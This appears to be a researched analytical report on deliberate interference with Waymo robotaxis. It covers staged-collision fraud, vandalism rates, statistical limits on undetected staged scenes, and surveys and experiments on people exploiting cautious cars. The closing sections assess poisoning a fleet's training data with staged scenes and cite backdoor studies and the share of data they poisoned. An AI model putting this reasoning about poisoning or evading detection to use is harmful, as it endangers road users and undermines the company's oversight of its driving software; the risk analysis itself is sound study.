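Waymo's money is an attraction for people who might stage a collision. Motor1, a car news site, quotes online comments about a man who was trying to get Waymo to deal with his accident. One commenter wrote that Google owned Waymo and could "easily pay whatever it cost". Another told him to get a lawyer. The dispute seems to have been genuine, so the comments show only that people see Waymo as able to pay.

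Waymo might also settle a small claim because fighting it would cost more. If it did so too readily, word could spread.

Predictable braking makes a collision safer to fake, since a person can be more confident that a robotaxi will stop than that a human driver will. But it also makes an injury claim harder to support, because a believable injury depends on the car failing to stop in time. The San Francisco car wasn't moving, and the Los Angeles car was moving at 4 miles per hour.

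A stationary robotaxi can still be involved in a real injury, and an investigator who assumed otherwise could wrongly dismiss a claim. Jenifer Hanki, a cyclist, is suing Waymo over an incident in February 2025. According to The Frisc's account of the lawsuit, passengers opened the door of a stopped Waymo into a bike lane, and the impact threw her into a second Waymo.

A Waymo's cameras are probably the strongest deterrent, because they record what happens on every side of the car, and people who fake crashes usually rely on a confused driver and a lack of good witnesses. The recordings are presumably why Waymo could describe the cyclist's movements in such detail. They are less useful for establishing motive, and in both cases they apparently weren't enough to establish whether there had been an impact. Waymo also controls the recordings, and Hanki's lawyer was still negotiating over which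 of the company's information could be released in court.

Someone making a false claim for compensation also has to give a name and stay in contact with the company, whereas the Denver egg-thrower could drive away after each attack. One commenter quoted by Motor1 warned the man against giving Waymo repeated statements, because the company might be looking for inconsistencies that it could call insurance fraud. A person who knew about the cameras and expected such scrutiny might well target an ordinary car instead.

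### What a fraudster would want from the fleet

Unlike most of the protesters, pranksters and vandals, people who stage collisions for money have a reason to hide what they are doing. They have to make the scene believable and can't boast about it afterwards.

Someone who stages a collision for money also has reason to repeat the fraud, even after a failed attempt. If a false claim has a one in five chance of bringing in $5,000, each attempt is worth $1,000 on average, before costs. But a name that kept appearing in claims against Waymo would soon attract attention, so a careful fraudster would need other people to make some of them. Repeated fraud would therefore tend to need the kind of organisation that staged-crash groups already have.

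A fraudster may be fairly patient, since a claim can take months to settle, but they eventually find out whether the fraud worked. Someone trying to change the fleet's behaviour might wait just as long and never find out whether they had succeeded.

A fraudster who stages a collision doesn't need to know that Waymo trains on recordings, and would gain nothing from misleading the next version of the software. If anything, they would want the cars to keep behaving the same way around people, because a change could stop the fraud from working.

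A fleet would probably learn very little that is false from the recordings themselves, because the car drove well in both cases. In San Francisco it stopped for a cyclist and stayed still, and in Los Angeles it slowed for a pedestrian who came back.

A fraudster who stages a collision hides the intention but has to report it to Waymo as an accident to get money. The claim gives Waymo's staff a reason to find the recording and study it closely. Someone trying to poison the training data would instead want a scene that looks so ordinary that nobody complains about it.

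The skills used to stage collisions could still transfer to misleading a fleet. A manipulator with enough money could pay people to stage quiet scenes, just as organisers of insurance fraud pay people to sit in cars. The helpers wouldn't need to understand fleet learning or care about the result, and regular pay could keep them doing work so boring that volunteers like Riley Walz's would probably quit. Neither of the 2024 reports contains any sign of such an arrangement.

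## How often interference happens

No police force, regulator or company appears to publish a running count of attacks on robotaxis. Reporters have counted attacks in a few places, but there is no national figure. Any estimate has to start from records that officials and companies keep for other reasons.

### What officials and companies do count

An attack on a robotaxi creates a public record only if somebody reports it. Parking tickets are easier to count because every ticket creates a record. Waymo's cars got 589 tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025, and another 4,131 in 2026 by July 19, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026).

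The city's transit agency has a dispatch category that comes slightly closer to a count of interference. Hoodline (2026) reports that the agency created the category, called "Driverless Car Incident", after bus and trolley drivers kept reporting stalled robotaxis, some of which took up to an hour to clear. But the category covers cars that are in the way for any reason, so it presumably includes both cars trapped by a prankster's cone and cars stopped by their own software.

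Most people never hear about the incidents in local police files. *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans* (The Truth About Cars, 2021) describes newly released police reports from Chandler and Tempe, some of them about erratic driving by the vans. Only a few of the incidents had made the news.

Victims don't always go to the police either. In 2024, two men stopped a Waymo to get the phone number of the woman inside. She told NBC Bay Area that she hadn't filed a report because she didn't think the police would do anything. Her case became public because she posted about it and talked to reporters.

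Waymo publishes a lot of data, but none of it is about attacks. According to its release notes, the company's downloads cover miles driven in each city, crashes with their federal report numbers, and comparisons with human drivers. The notes even discuss three collisions with small animals. The Frisc found that Waymo's reports to the state of California mention a raccoon and a vacuum cleaner.

Waymo could probably count attacks. Its staff already check crash videos to see whether an airbag went off, and the company produced a total for the Denver eggings. But nobody requires it to publish a count, and it may worry that doing so would frighten riders or encourage imitators.

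### What 1,692 crash records contain

The crash reports that companies file under the Standing General Order are the only national data on collisions involving self-driving cars. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the reports from July 2021 to December 2024 to compare robotaxis with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. They were not looking for attacks, but the way they cleaned the data shows how easily an attack could be dropped from it.

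The 1,692 initial records described only 977 incidents, because companies often file several updates on one crash and sometimes two companies report the same one, as General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise did. Counting records instead of incidents would give a total 73 per cent too high.

The researchers then dropped 239 incidents for at least one of three reasons:

- 107 happened while the automated system wasn't driving
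- 88 happened somewhere other than a public road
- 76 weren't really crashes, such as a car running over small debris or a parking gate's arm coming down on it

Two more had narratives too incomplete to use, which left 736. It isn't clear how the researchers handled any reports of people kicking or climbing on a car. They might have excluded them as not crashes, counted them as collisions with pedestrians or put them under "other".

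For each incident, the researchers recorded whether the automated system was driving, whether the road was public, what type of crash it was, whether the robotaxi was mainly responsible and whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They had no category for intent, so the results would not distinguish a pedestrian who stumbled into a car from one who attacked it or one who faked an injury.

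Pedestrians were involved in 39 of the 736 crashes. The researchers counted a pedestrian only if there was contact, so they would not have counted someone who stepped out to make a car brake and then walked off. Even if all 39 people touched the cars on purpose, that would be about 11 cases a year across every company in the sample. That is a rough ceiling, and the real number is probably much lower, though the excluded incidents could include a few more. Police files would be little help in finding such cases, because 33 of the 39 crashes were too minor for a reasonable person to report.

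The study also found that in about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle in only two crashes that involved two vehicles and seemed serious enough to report to police. Drivers could therefore have staged at most two such crashes by braking sharply in front of a robotaxi, although the figure wouldn't include gentler bumps.

Repeating the exercise will get harder. Nearly all the narratives contained redactions, and companies had blacked out some completely. Teoh and colleagues say reading every narrative is unsustainable as the fleets grow. Federal reporting rules also changed in June 2025, which makes it hard to compare minor crashes from before and after the change. Waymo dropped one of its own comparisons with human drivers for this reason.

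Companies don't have to report their mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Outsiders therefore can't work out how often other companies' cars crash per mile, let alone how often people attack them.

### Attacks per million miles

Chandler's 21 incidents in two years are the best starting point for a rate, but the vans' mileage is missing. Waymo publishes only the miles its cars drive with no human driver, and these vans usually had one. If they drove 25,000 miles a day around Phoenix, they would have covered 9.1 million miles a year. That is over two-fifths of what Waymo's driverless cars covered there in 2024, when the company was running a full taxi service, so 25,000 is probably too high for an early test programme.

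Two years at that pace comes to 18.25 million miles, so 21 attacks works out to about 1.2 per million miles. If the vans drove less, the rate was higher, reaching 2.3 at half the mileage. It is unclear how the elderly rock-thrower was counted, but this matters less, since a true total of 25 incidents would raise the rate only to 1.4.

The small number of incidents adds to the uncertainty. Waymo uses a standard Poisson method for rare events to put error bars on its crash rates. For a count of 21 attacks, the same method gives a range of 13 to 32, or about 0.7 to 1.8 attacks per million miles. But the method assumes that the incidents are independent, and in Chandler one Jeep was involved in six of them.

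If each person's attacks occur as a group, the variance of the total number of attacks is roughly the sum of the squared group sizes. The Jeep driver made six attacks, the elderly man made four, and 11 other people made one each, so the sum is 36 + 16 + 11 = 63, compared with 21 if all the attacks were independent. The error bars should therefore be about 1.7 times as wide (√3).

San Francisco's mileage figures make it possible to see how much one person can distort a rate. Prosecutors charged one defendant with 17 attacks on Waymos over three days in June 2024. KQED's *Suspect in 17 Waymo Tire-Slashings Was Caught by Robotaxis' Cameras, Investigators Say* also reports that one of the two official accounts of the case put the number of vandalised cars at 20. Waymo's driverless cars covered 13.5 million miles in the city that year, or roughly 110,000 in an average three days.

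The 17 alleged attacks amount to about 150 per million miles over those three days, or 1.3 per million over the whole year. Both rates are valid, but neither would help anyone predict the following week. The yearly rate is close to Chandler's, probably by coincidence, because it leaves out all other people's interference with Waymos in San Francisco in 2024.

Interference is worse in Denver, where Waymo attributes about 30 eggings in less than three months to one man. Waymo's published mileage doesn't yet cover the city, but the whole fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf, or 48 million in 12 weeks. If 1 per cent of those miles were in Denver, the local rate would be about 60 eggings per million miles. If 5 per cent were, it would be about 12. Across the whole fleet, it would be 0.6. These rates count only one man's eggings, so they would fall to zero if he stopped.

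### Counting people as well

The number of attackers is more stable than the number of attacks, but harder to find out. In Chandler, two men carried out ten of the attacks. If a different person carried out each of the others, 13 to 17 people were involved, depending on how the newspaper counted the elderly man's attacks. At the assumed mileage, that is 0.7 to 0.9 attackers per million miles. The true number could be lower, because police didn't identify everyone and the same unidentified person may have carried out more than one attack.

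| Place and period | Attacks | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chandler, two years to December 2018 | 21 to 25 | At most 13 to 17 |
| San Francisco, three days in June 2024 | 17 charged | 1 defendant |
| San Francisco, July and August 2025 | 4 charged | 1 defendant |
| Denver, September to November 2026 | About 30 | Probably 1 |

Only the Chandler row is meant to count everyone. Each of the other rows covers one person, and the San Francisco charges are allegations. If the charges are accurate, three people carried out about 51 attacks, so assuming a different attacker each time would overestimate the number of attackers by a factor of 17.

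The average of these cases, about one persistent attacker a year, does not apply to cities in general, because the table includes only places where somebody attacked robotaxis repeatedly. None of the repeat offenders in the files was in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, where Waymo had driven about 97 million miles by June 2026. In Los Angeles, crowds have burned cars instead, and a count of attackers there would be almost meaningless because nobody knows how many people took part.

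### How much comes to light

These figures cover only interference that became public. The detection probability is the chance that somebody notices an act, recognises it as deliberate and makes it public.

Egging is easy to notice but less reliably reported. Fewer than a quarter of the Denver eggings appeared in the police file, according to figures in Slashdot, and the rest became public only because Waymo gave reporters its own total. If the man responsible had stopped after three eggings, probably nobody outside Waymo would have heard of him.

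Even people who know that something happened and have an obvious reason to report it often don't. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers did not report over half of all US crashes in 2019 to the police, including about a third of the crashes that caused injuries.

A quiet staged scene could fail to become public at any of three steps. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody at the company looks closely at the recording, a 20 per cent chance that they then recognise the scene as staged, and a 50 per cent chance that the company or somebody else then makes it public. The detection probability is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1 per cent. These numbers are made up, and the true ones could be much higher or lower, but the result can be very small without an extreme assumption at any one step.

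### What the lack of known cases rules out

None of the protesters, vandals, pranksters and possible fraudsters in the public record is known to have staged scenes to poison a fleet's training data. An obscure court file or company report could still contain a case, and it isn't clear that anybody has searched for one systematically. If there really are no publicly known cases, that limits how common such attempts can be.

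If known cases occurred at a constant rate of λ per million miles, the chance of seeing none in M million miles would be e^(−λM), which is about 5 per cent when λM is 3. At any rate above 3/M, the chance of seeing at least one known case would therefore be more than 95 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Dividing 3 by 271.3 gives at most 0.011 known cases per million miles, or about one per 90 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet covers about 208 million miles a year, so there should be at most about 2.3 known cases a year.

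The fleet has probably driven another 90 million miles since June, which would lower the limit to about 1.7 a year. But a scene staged in October might not have come to light yet. The June total is safer to use because cases from before then have had at least five months to surface.

The limit on *all* staged scenes, known and unknown, depends on the detection probability. If only a fraction p of them become known, the limit has to be divided by p:

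| Detection probability | Most staged scenes a year consistent with no known cases |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 23 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,300 |

If 1 per cent of staged scenes became public, the upper limit would be about 1.1 scenes per million miles, almost the same as the minimum rate of attacks on the vans in Chandler. People could be staging scenes to mislead the fleet that often, and the public might not know of a single case. The limit is high because so few scenes would become public, so it is not evidence that anyone is staging them, and the true number could easily be zero.

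These calculations assume that the rate per mile stays constant, which is doubtful. A bigger fleet meets more people, but the number who want to mislead it doesn't grow in proportion. Suppose instead that known cases occur at a steady rate per *year*. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. About six years without a known case would mean at most one known case every two years. If each staged scene had a 1 per cent chance of being detected, the limit would be about 50 staged scenes a year, less than a quarter of the limit based on mileage.

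The rate could also be rising. Waymo's cars drove more than 80 per cent of their 271.3 million miles after the end of 2024, so most of the evidence is recent. If more people have since learned how fleets are trained, data from the earlier years are of little use for predicting the current rate.

The other assumption is that scenes are independent, but somebody trying to poison a fleet's data would need to stage many of them. The 230 scenes could be the work of very few people. At the Denver man's pace of about 130 eggings a year, two people could stage that many within a year.

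It makes more sense to treat a whole campaign as one event. Suppose each manipulator stages 30 scenes and each scene has an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming known. The chance that at least one becomes known is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. Dividing 2.3 by 0.26 gives a limit of about nine campaigns a year, or about 265 scenes. This lowers the limit on people from 230 to nine, while the limit on scenes hardly changes.

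That holds only if each scene carries a new risk of discovery. Someone who used the same car each time would run that risk, but a manipulator whose scenes all looked like ordinary traffic might be as safe on the thirtieth scene as on the first. If the chance of discovery were 1 per cent for the whole campaign, the limit would return to 230 people a year, who together could stage nearly 7,000 scenes.

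## Surveys and experiments on exploiting cautious cars

Drivers who pull out in front of a robotaxi and pedestrians who step off the kerb because they know it will brake are exploiting its caution. Both count as interference, but hardly anyone would report them, so counts of attacks leave them out. Researchers have instead asked people whether they would take advantage of a cautious car, and a few have run experiments in which people could do so.

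### What residents told the regulator

In *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, Nordhoff (2023) analysed 325 of the comments (2,283 sentences) that people sent to California's Public Utilities Commission about paid robotaxi rides in San Francisco between February 2020 and August 2023. Most of the commenters seem to have encountered the cars as pedestrians, cyclists or drivers of other vehicles.

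Nordhoff read the comments for themes and drew up a list of keywords for each theme. A computer program then counted a sentence towards a theme if it contained at least two of the keywords. The most common complaints were:

- near-misses and other dangerous encounters (76 sentences)
- having no driver to make eye contact with or shout at (76)
- blocked traffic, including buses and ambulances (52)
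- poor access for disabled people (51)
- cameras and privacy (42)

The counts are rough. The program found no sentences about illegal driving, although Nordhoff quotes several people who described it, including one who saw a Cruise car run a stop sign. It found only one sentence praising the cars' safety, but Nordhoff quotes eight comments that praise it. People also chose whether to comment, and Safe Street Rebel hoped its cones would prompt more residents who were angry to comment, so the comments can't show what the city as a whole thought.

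They do show that some critics knew the companies were learning from the streets. Several called residents "guinea pigs". One wrote that if the cars ever became safe, it would be thanks to thousands of San Franciscans who had faced the danger and would get none of the profit. That is part of what a poisoner needs to know. But these people wanted the regulator to stop the experiment, and nobody asked them whether they would interfere with a car themselves.

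### Asking drivers if they would cut in

A 2016 survey of drivers by the London School of Economics and the tyre maker Goodyear found that combative drivers were looking forward to self-driving cars because they expected the cars to be easy to bully, according to TechRadar's *Road rage drivers will bully self-driving cars, suggests study*.

Peng Liu, a researcher at Zhejiang University in China, and three colleagues tested the idea in 2020 with 495 people from China and 503 from South Korea. Participants read about 11 situations and rated how likely they were to behave aggressively in each, from 1 to 10 (Liu 2022, *Social interactions between human and machine drivers*). In one, a slow car was ahead of them in the middle lane, and they rated how likely they were to overtake it on the right, which is considered rude. Some participants read that the other car was automated and others that a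 person was driving it.

Overall, people were more willing to be aggressive towards the automated car. Men and younger people reported more aggressive intentions than women and older people. Disliking self-driving cars was only weakly correlated with willingness to bully them (0.087), and accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation between people (0.087² ≈ 0.008). It accounted for about 3 per cent in China, and there was no clear link in South Korea.

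Liu's definition of bullying covers improper or violent behaviour meant to damage or obstruct other vehicles. Overtaking on the wrong side is much milder, and a driver who does it probably just wants to get past. A high score on this questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of who would slash a tyre.

A follow-up, *Is it OK to bully automated cars?*, examined how people judge someone else's aggression. Its 956 participants watched a video of a car repeatedly braking hard in front of another vehicle, much as Waymo's former contract driver did in Tempe. They judged the braking less harshly when the victim was an automated car, but only if the questions reminded them that it was automated. In another of Liu's surveys, 622 people said various annoying manoeuvres would make them angrier if a self-driving car was responsible.

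Other results are less consistent. Liu and a colleague found no difference in how polite people intended to be towards automated and ordinary cars. Wong's *Who Has The Right of Way, Autonomous Vehicles or Drivers?* surveyed 600 drivers in the UK and Hong Kong. Liu reports that they expected to treat both kinds of car alike, except that they were more likely to keep going in front of an automated car when they thought they had the right of way. That is closer to insisting on their own right of way than to taking the car's. Another study that Liu cites found that only people with an aggressive or moderate driving style intended to be more aggressive towards automated cars. The effect is probably real, but it seems to depend on the driver and on what the survey asks.

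### Dislike is a poor guide

Many people dislike or distrust robotaxis. In August 2025, YouGov found that 53 per cent of 1,002 US adults wouldn't be comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances. The Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) reports that 42 per cent of the 1,053 Londoners YouGov polled for it in June 2026 opposed introducing the cars and 29 per cent supported it. A poll by a campaign group that wants stricter rules found that 36 per cent of people in Austin and 22 per cent in Houston considered the cars safe, according to FOX 4's *Poll*.

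Opinion can be more favourable in cities that have robotaxis. In San Francisco, 54 per cent of political moderates favoured the cars and 10 per cent opposed them, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, though progressives were more suspicious.

No pollster appears to have asked recently whether people approve of vandalising robotaxis. Opposition to robotaxis would be a poor proxy for approval of vandalism, because someone can want the cars off the road without wanting them vandalised.

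In *America meets the self-driving car*, Batur and Pendyala come closest to asking about exploitation. They surveyed 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026, and about one in five said they would step out more readily in front of an approaching self-driving car than one driven by a person. People who had ridden in a self-driving car were roughly three times as likely to say so.

Only 7 per cent of the sample had taken such a ride. If the overall figure was exactly 20 per cent, about 53 per cent of past riders and 18 per cent of everyone else would have agreed. Riders also trusted the technology more, so people who like robotaxis seem to be the most willing to step out in front of one.

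The same combination of trust and exploitation appears in nine experiments described on the website of the NOMIS Foundation, a research funder. Participants played economic games with either a person or an AI system. They expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they repaid its cooperation less often and exploited it more.

### A game of chicken at the crossing

In a paper published online in 2016 and in print in 2018, Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, used game theory to explain why trust in self-driving cars might lead people to step out in front of them. According to UC Santa Cruz, his model suggests that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity because the cars avoid risk. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 summary for planners, he imagined Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050.

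The payoffs below are made up to illustrate the argument. Each cell lists the pedestrian's payoff first, then the driver's.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 1, −1 | −1,000, −500 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

A pedestrian who crosses first saves a little time, which is worth 1, and a driver who yields loses the same amount. A collision is terrible for both, though worse for the pedestrian. With a human driver, the game has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Either the pedestrian crosses and the driver yields, or the pedestrian waits and the driver keeps going.

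The pedestrian can't be sure what the driver will do. If the chance that the car keeps going is p, crossing is worth (1 − p) − 1,000p on average, or 1 − 1,001p. Waiting is worth 0, so crossing is better only if p is below about 0.1 per cent. If a distracted driver fails to stop one time in a hundred, crossing is worth about −9, so a sensible pedestrian waits. But if the car is certain to yield, the right-hand column no longer applies, and crossing is always worth 1.

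The pedestrian in this game has nothing against the car and only wants to get across sooner.

The argument only works if pedestrians can recognise a self-driving car, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. Today's robotaxis are easy to recognise by the conspicuous sensors on their roofs. Pedestrians must also believe that the car will stop, and many of the San Franciscans who wrote to the regulator didn't. One wrote "I don't want to play chicken with a robot car", because it might not see them. For someone that worried, p is far above 0.1 per cent.

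People may not calculate like this. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (2023) compared four game-theory models and concluded that drivers and pedestrians at crossings without signals don't behave as the Nash equilibrium predicts. Millard-Ball's model is therefore better for explaining why exploitation is tempting than for predicting how many people will do it.

### Twenty turns at a one-lane bridge

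One experiment counted how many people exploited a cautious car, though only in an online game. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a participant and a simulated self-driving car approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Whichever car starts closer to the bridge has the right of way.

The participants, all from the US, were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each played 20 rounds, which lasted at most 26 seconds each. A round paid 13 cents, minus one cent for every two seconds the participant took to get across. The self-driving car started closer in half the rounds, so each participant had ten chances to go when it was the car's turn.

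The car was always cautious for 18 participants. If the car had the right of way and the participant drove onto the bridge anyway, it backed off to avoid a crash. Cooper and colleagues called it bullying when a participant forced the car back and finished first, or blocked it until time ran out.

The other 37 participants met a car that retaliated. It honked while a participant was bullying it, and in the next round it drove onto the bridge and blocked the way for 18 seconds, honking throughout. If the participant then respected the right of way, the car cooperated again in the following round.

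The researchers calculated this response in advance. In game theory, a Stackelberg leader commits to a policy π, and the other player, the follower, chooses the best reply to it, b(π). A Stackelberg punishment is the policy that earns the leader the most while keeping the follower's payoff at or below a cap θ:

maximise V_car(π, b(π)) subject to V_human(π, b(π)) ≤ θ

Without a cap, the car's best policy was to bully the participant by always crossing first. The harshest possible punishment was to block the participant forever. Cooper and colleagues set the cap, θ, at two cents, so the car held the participant up for a while and then finished crossing.

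| | Always cautious car | Punishing car |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 37 |
| Never bullied | 2 | 6 |
| Bullied once | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |

Of the 55 participants, 47 (85 per cent) bullied the car at least once. All 16 who bullied the cautious car did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 (55 per cent) who bullied the punishing car. Most people stopped after a few rounds of punishment. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 500 experiments (p = 0.0016).

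In the researchers' simplified model of the game, a participant seems to have earned about 12 cents if the car yielded and 10 if the car went first. People therefore took the car's turn to gain only about two cents, and a single punishment cost them at least eight.

Most people who met the cautious car also knew that they were behaving badly. Only 32 per cent described their own driving as fair, while 91 per cent said the car's was. One explained that the other car was "completely submissive". Among those who met the punishing car, 73 per cent considered their own driving fair.

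Only the punishing car honked, so the lost money alone may not have changed people's behaviour. Cooper and colleagues noticed that people didn't understand the retaliation without the horn. Participants' comments afterwards mostly mentioned the slow next round, though, so the delay probably mattered more than the horn.

The game also made bullying unusually attractive because nobody could get hurt, no other drivers were watching, and the pay rewarded speed. Retaliation would be much harder for a robotaxi, since it rarely meets the same driver twice in a row, and blocking a real street for 18 seconds would delay everyone behind it.

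Participants who met the punishing car changed how it drove in the next round, but none of them seems to have wanted that. They saw the change almost immediately, and it cost them money.

### A driver dressed as a seat

In 2015 researchers at Stanford University wanted to see how people behave around a driverless car on a real street, but California law still required someone in the driver's seat. So they hid the driver inside a car-seat costume, fitted a Volkswagen with fake sensors and labelled it "Stanford Autonomous Car" (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, *Ghost Driver*, 2016).

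Over three days on a university campus, researchers filmed 49 encounters with a car at a crosswalk and 18 at a traffic circle, where most involved cyclists. Of the 30 people they interviewed, 26 thought the car was driving itself.

People mostly behaved as they would around any car, apart from looking for the driver and taking photographs. Only two of the 67 clearly avoided walking in front of the car, both on the second day, when the driver deliberately drove jerkily and moved off again just as people were about to cross. Even then, only one person seemed upset.

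Nobody appears to have blocked or teased the car in the 67 encounters. But by the rule of three, that result is compatible with up to about 4.5 per cent of people doing so (3/67), which would be a lot of people in a city. Pedestrians also had little to exploit, because they already had the right of way at the crosswalk. And students in Silicon Valley may be unusually friendly towards such a car.

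Hidden-driver cars have met worse treatment elsewhere. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (2020) describes several cases, from playful to aggressive, of "griefing", an online gaming term for harassing other players. Liu's follow-up adapted its video of repeated braking from one of them. These cases show that some people will harass a car they believe is driverless, even one that is there only for a study, but a collection of examples can't show how common that is.

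Larger studies have had other aims. In *I, AV*, for example, Large, Hallewell and colleagues observed 520 pedestrians around a car with a hidden driver to test whether human-like features on the car would help it communicate.

Drivers have taken advantage of cautious cars more readily than pedestrians have. In a Dutch field experiment that Liu describes, drivers encountered an ordinary car and one made to look automated by hiding its driver. They pulled out into smaller gaps in front of the seemingly automated car and left it less room after overtaking it.

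### Cutting in on real Waymos

The best evidence from ordinary traffic comes from Waymo's recordings. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 clips of about nine seconds each for cars that changed lanes directly in front of another vehicle. They found 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo and 3,172 ahead of a human-driven car.

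| | Ahead of a Waymo | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gap under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

If drivers had treated Waymos like other cars, about 114 fewer of the 706 gaps (roughly one in six) would have been under 10 metres. The difference remained when the researchers compared only cases where the car behind was travelling at similar speeds. But the closest and most dangerous cut-ins were rarer in front of Waymos, so these drivers were probably not trying to cause a crash.

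The researchers suggest that some drivers deliberately exploit Waymos and others simply feel safer in front of them. Drivers cut in on Waymos at higher speed, which the researchers see as a hint of exploitation. But the higher speed could equally make the short gap harmless, because in all but 61 of the 706 cases the driver was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap wasn't closing at that moment. Waymos also leave more space ahead than most drivers do, which makes it easier to cut in without thinking about who is driving.

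Passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said that other vehicles cut off their cautious robotaxis. In 2019, according to Gizmodo, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit said that drivers followed its test cars closely and sometimes didn't give way to them at four-way stops. He was surprised that people did this even though the cars were filming them. Cameras may deter someone from faking an injury, but they probably do little to deter a driver who expects no consequences.

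### Convenience and conspiracy

People may underreport in a survey how readily they would exploit a cautious car on the road, since most of those who bullied the cautious car knew it was unfair. The bridge game probably overstates it, because the game removed the danger and paid people to hurry. Neither gives a reliable percentage for real streets, but together with the Waymo recordings they make it likely that mild exploitation is common.

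That is compatible with the low rate of attacks in the public record, around one or two per million miles in Chandler. Cutting in takes no planning and leaves nothing to report, whereas the repeat offenders in police files had to look for robotaxis or keep returning to them, and several risked arrest. People who would take a car's turn for two cents won't necessarily go to that much effort to interfere with one.

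People who exploit the cars for convenience also have no reason to mislead anyone. Recordings of them look believable because the behaviour is real, and a fleet that learned from thousands of these recordings that drivers cut in closely would have learned something true. These drivers and pedestrians benefit from the cars' caution and would presumably prefer that Waymo not correct it, so drawing the company's attention to their behaviour would work against them.

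None of these studies measured organised or covert manipulation. Participants acted alone, benefited within seconds, and didn't have to keep a secret. A closer test of who would stage scenes to mislead a fleet would let people change how a car treats strangers months later, at some personal sacrifice and with no way of seeing whether it had worked. The bridge game suggests that many people would stop as soon as exploitation carried a significant penalty, but it only tested people who were trying to save time, and someone with a cause might continue.

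### Whether people have learned since 2023

Familiarity could make exploitation more common. Participants in the bridge game usually needed a few rounds to discover that the car would back off. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a similar effect with human drivers on a street in Rome, where residents calmly cross through traffic that makes tourists hesitate. San Franciscans have had several years to learn how Waymos behave.

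Past riders' greater willingness to cross in front of a self-driving car points the same way, but riding may not be the cause. Riders tend to be younger, richer and better educated, and people who already trusted the cars were probably more likely to try one. Most Americans also have little experience with the cars to learn from. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) puts the share of riders even lower than Batur and Pendyala do.

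Waymos had become noticeably more assertive by 2025, so a driver who learned in 2023 that they always gave way may since have found that they no longer do. The cut-in study can't show the effect of this change, because its data set dates from 2021. Waymo could repeat the analysis with its recordings from 2026 to see whether the two-metre difference has grown or shrunk.

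## From interference to poisoned training data

People who cone robotaxis, egg them or cut in front of them show that the cars have opponents and that their caution is easy to exploit. Getting from there to poisoned training data takes an argument with five premises:

1. Many people interfere with robotaxis.
2. Some of them want a lasting effect on how the cars drive.
3. Some of those people know that companies train the software on recordings.
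4. Some could stage enough believable scenes that get through selection and correction.
5. They could do it without the company noticing.

If all five are true, some of the people who interfere could poison a fleet's data, but it doesn't follow that any of them would bother to.

### Testing the premises

Many people interfere with robotaxis, if mild exploitation counts. But a few repeat offenders and drivers in a hurry make opponents seem more numerous than they are. This barely weakens the argument, because poisoning would need only a few people, though it does mean that a rise in interference would be weak evidence that the risk of poisoning is growing.

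It is much less clear that anyone wants to change the software. The people who did want a lasting effect, such as Safe Street Rebel and the San Francisco resident who coned off a dead-end street, wanted a regulator to act or the cars to stay away. People who complain that robotaxis are dangerous also have a good reason not to make them worse, because a badly trained car would endanger the pedestrians and cyclists they want to protect. Still, a less scrupulous opponent might welcome a few crashes if they ended robotaxi service, and a manipulator could try to make the cars useless without making them dangerous, for example by teaching them to avoid a neighbourhood. There is no public record of anyone saying they wanted either.

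Not knowing how the companies use their recordings probably wouldn't hold such a person back for long. In the known interviews and police files, there is no sign that anyone asked people who interfere whether they know what happens to the recordings, and many of them may never have thought about it. But Waymo publishes an outline of the process, and some of the San Franciscans who wrote to the regulator understood that the companies were learning from driving on the streets.

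The amount of data an attacker would have to stage is a bigger obstacle. In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) altered between 5 and 30 per cent of the training examples for software that predicts where other vehicles will go. This planted a backdoor, which makes a model give a chosen wrong answer whenever a particular pattern appears. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) used 10 to 40 per cent. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so 5 per cent would be about 200,000 miles of staged traffic every week.

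That comparison understates the manipulator's chances, because Waymo doesn't train on every mile and 5 per cent was only the lowest share that Messaoud and colleagues tested. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* says that an attack aimed at one narrow kind of mistake can succeed with a small number of carefully chosen examples. If Waymo had 1,000 recordings of some rare situation, 5 per cent would be 50 staged scenes. The Denver egg-thrower could produce that many in under five months at his pace.

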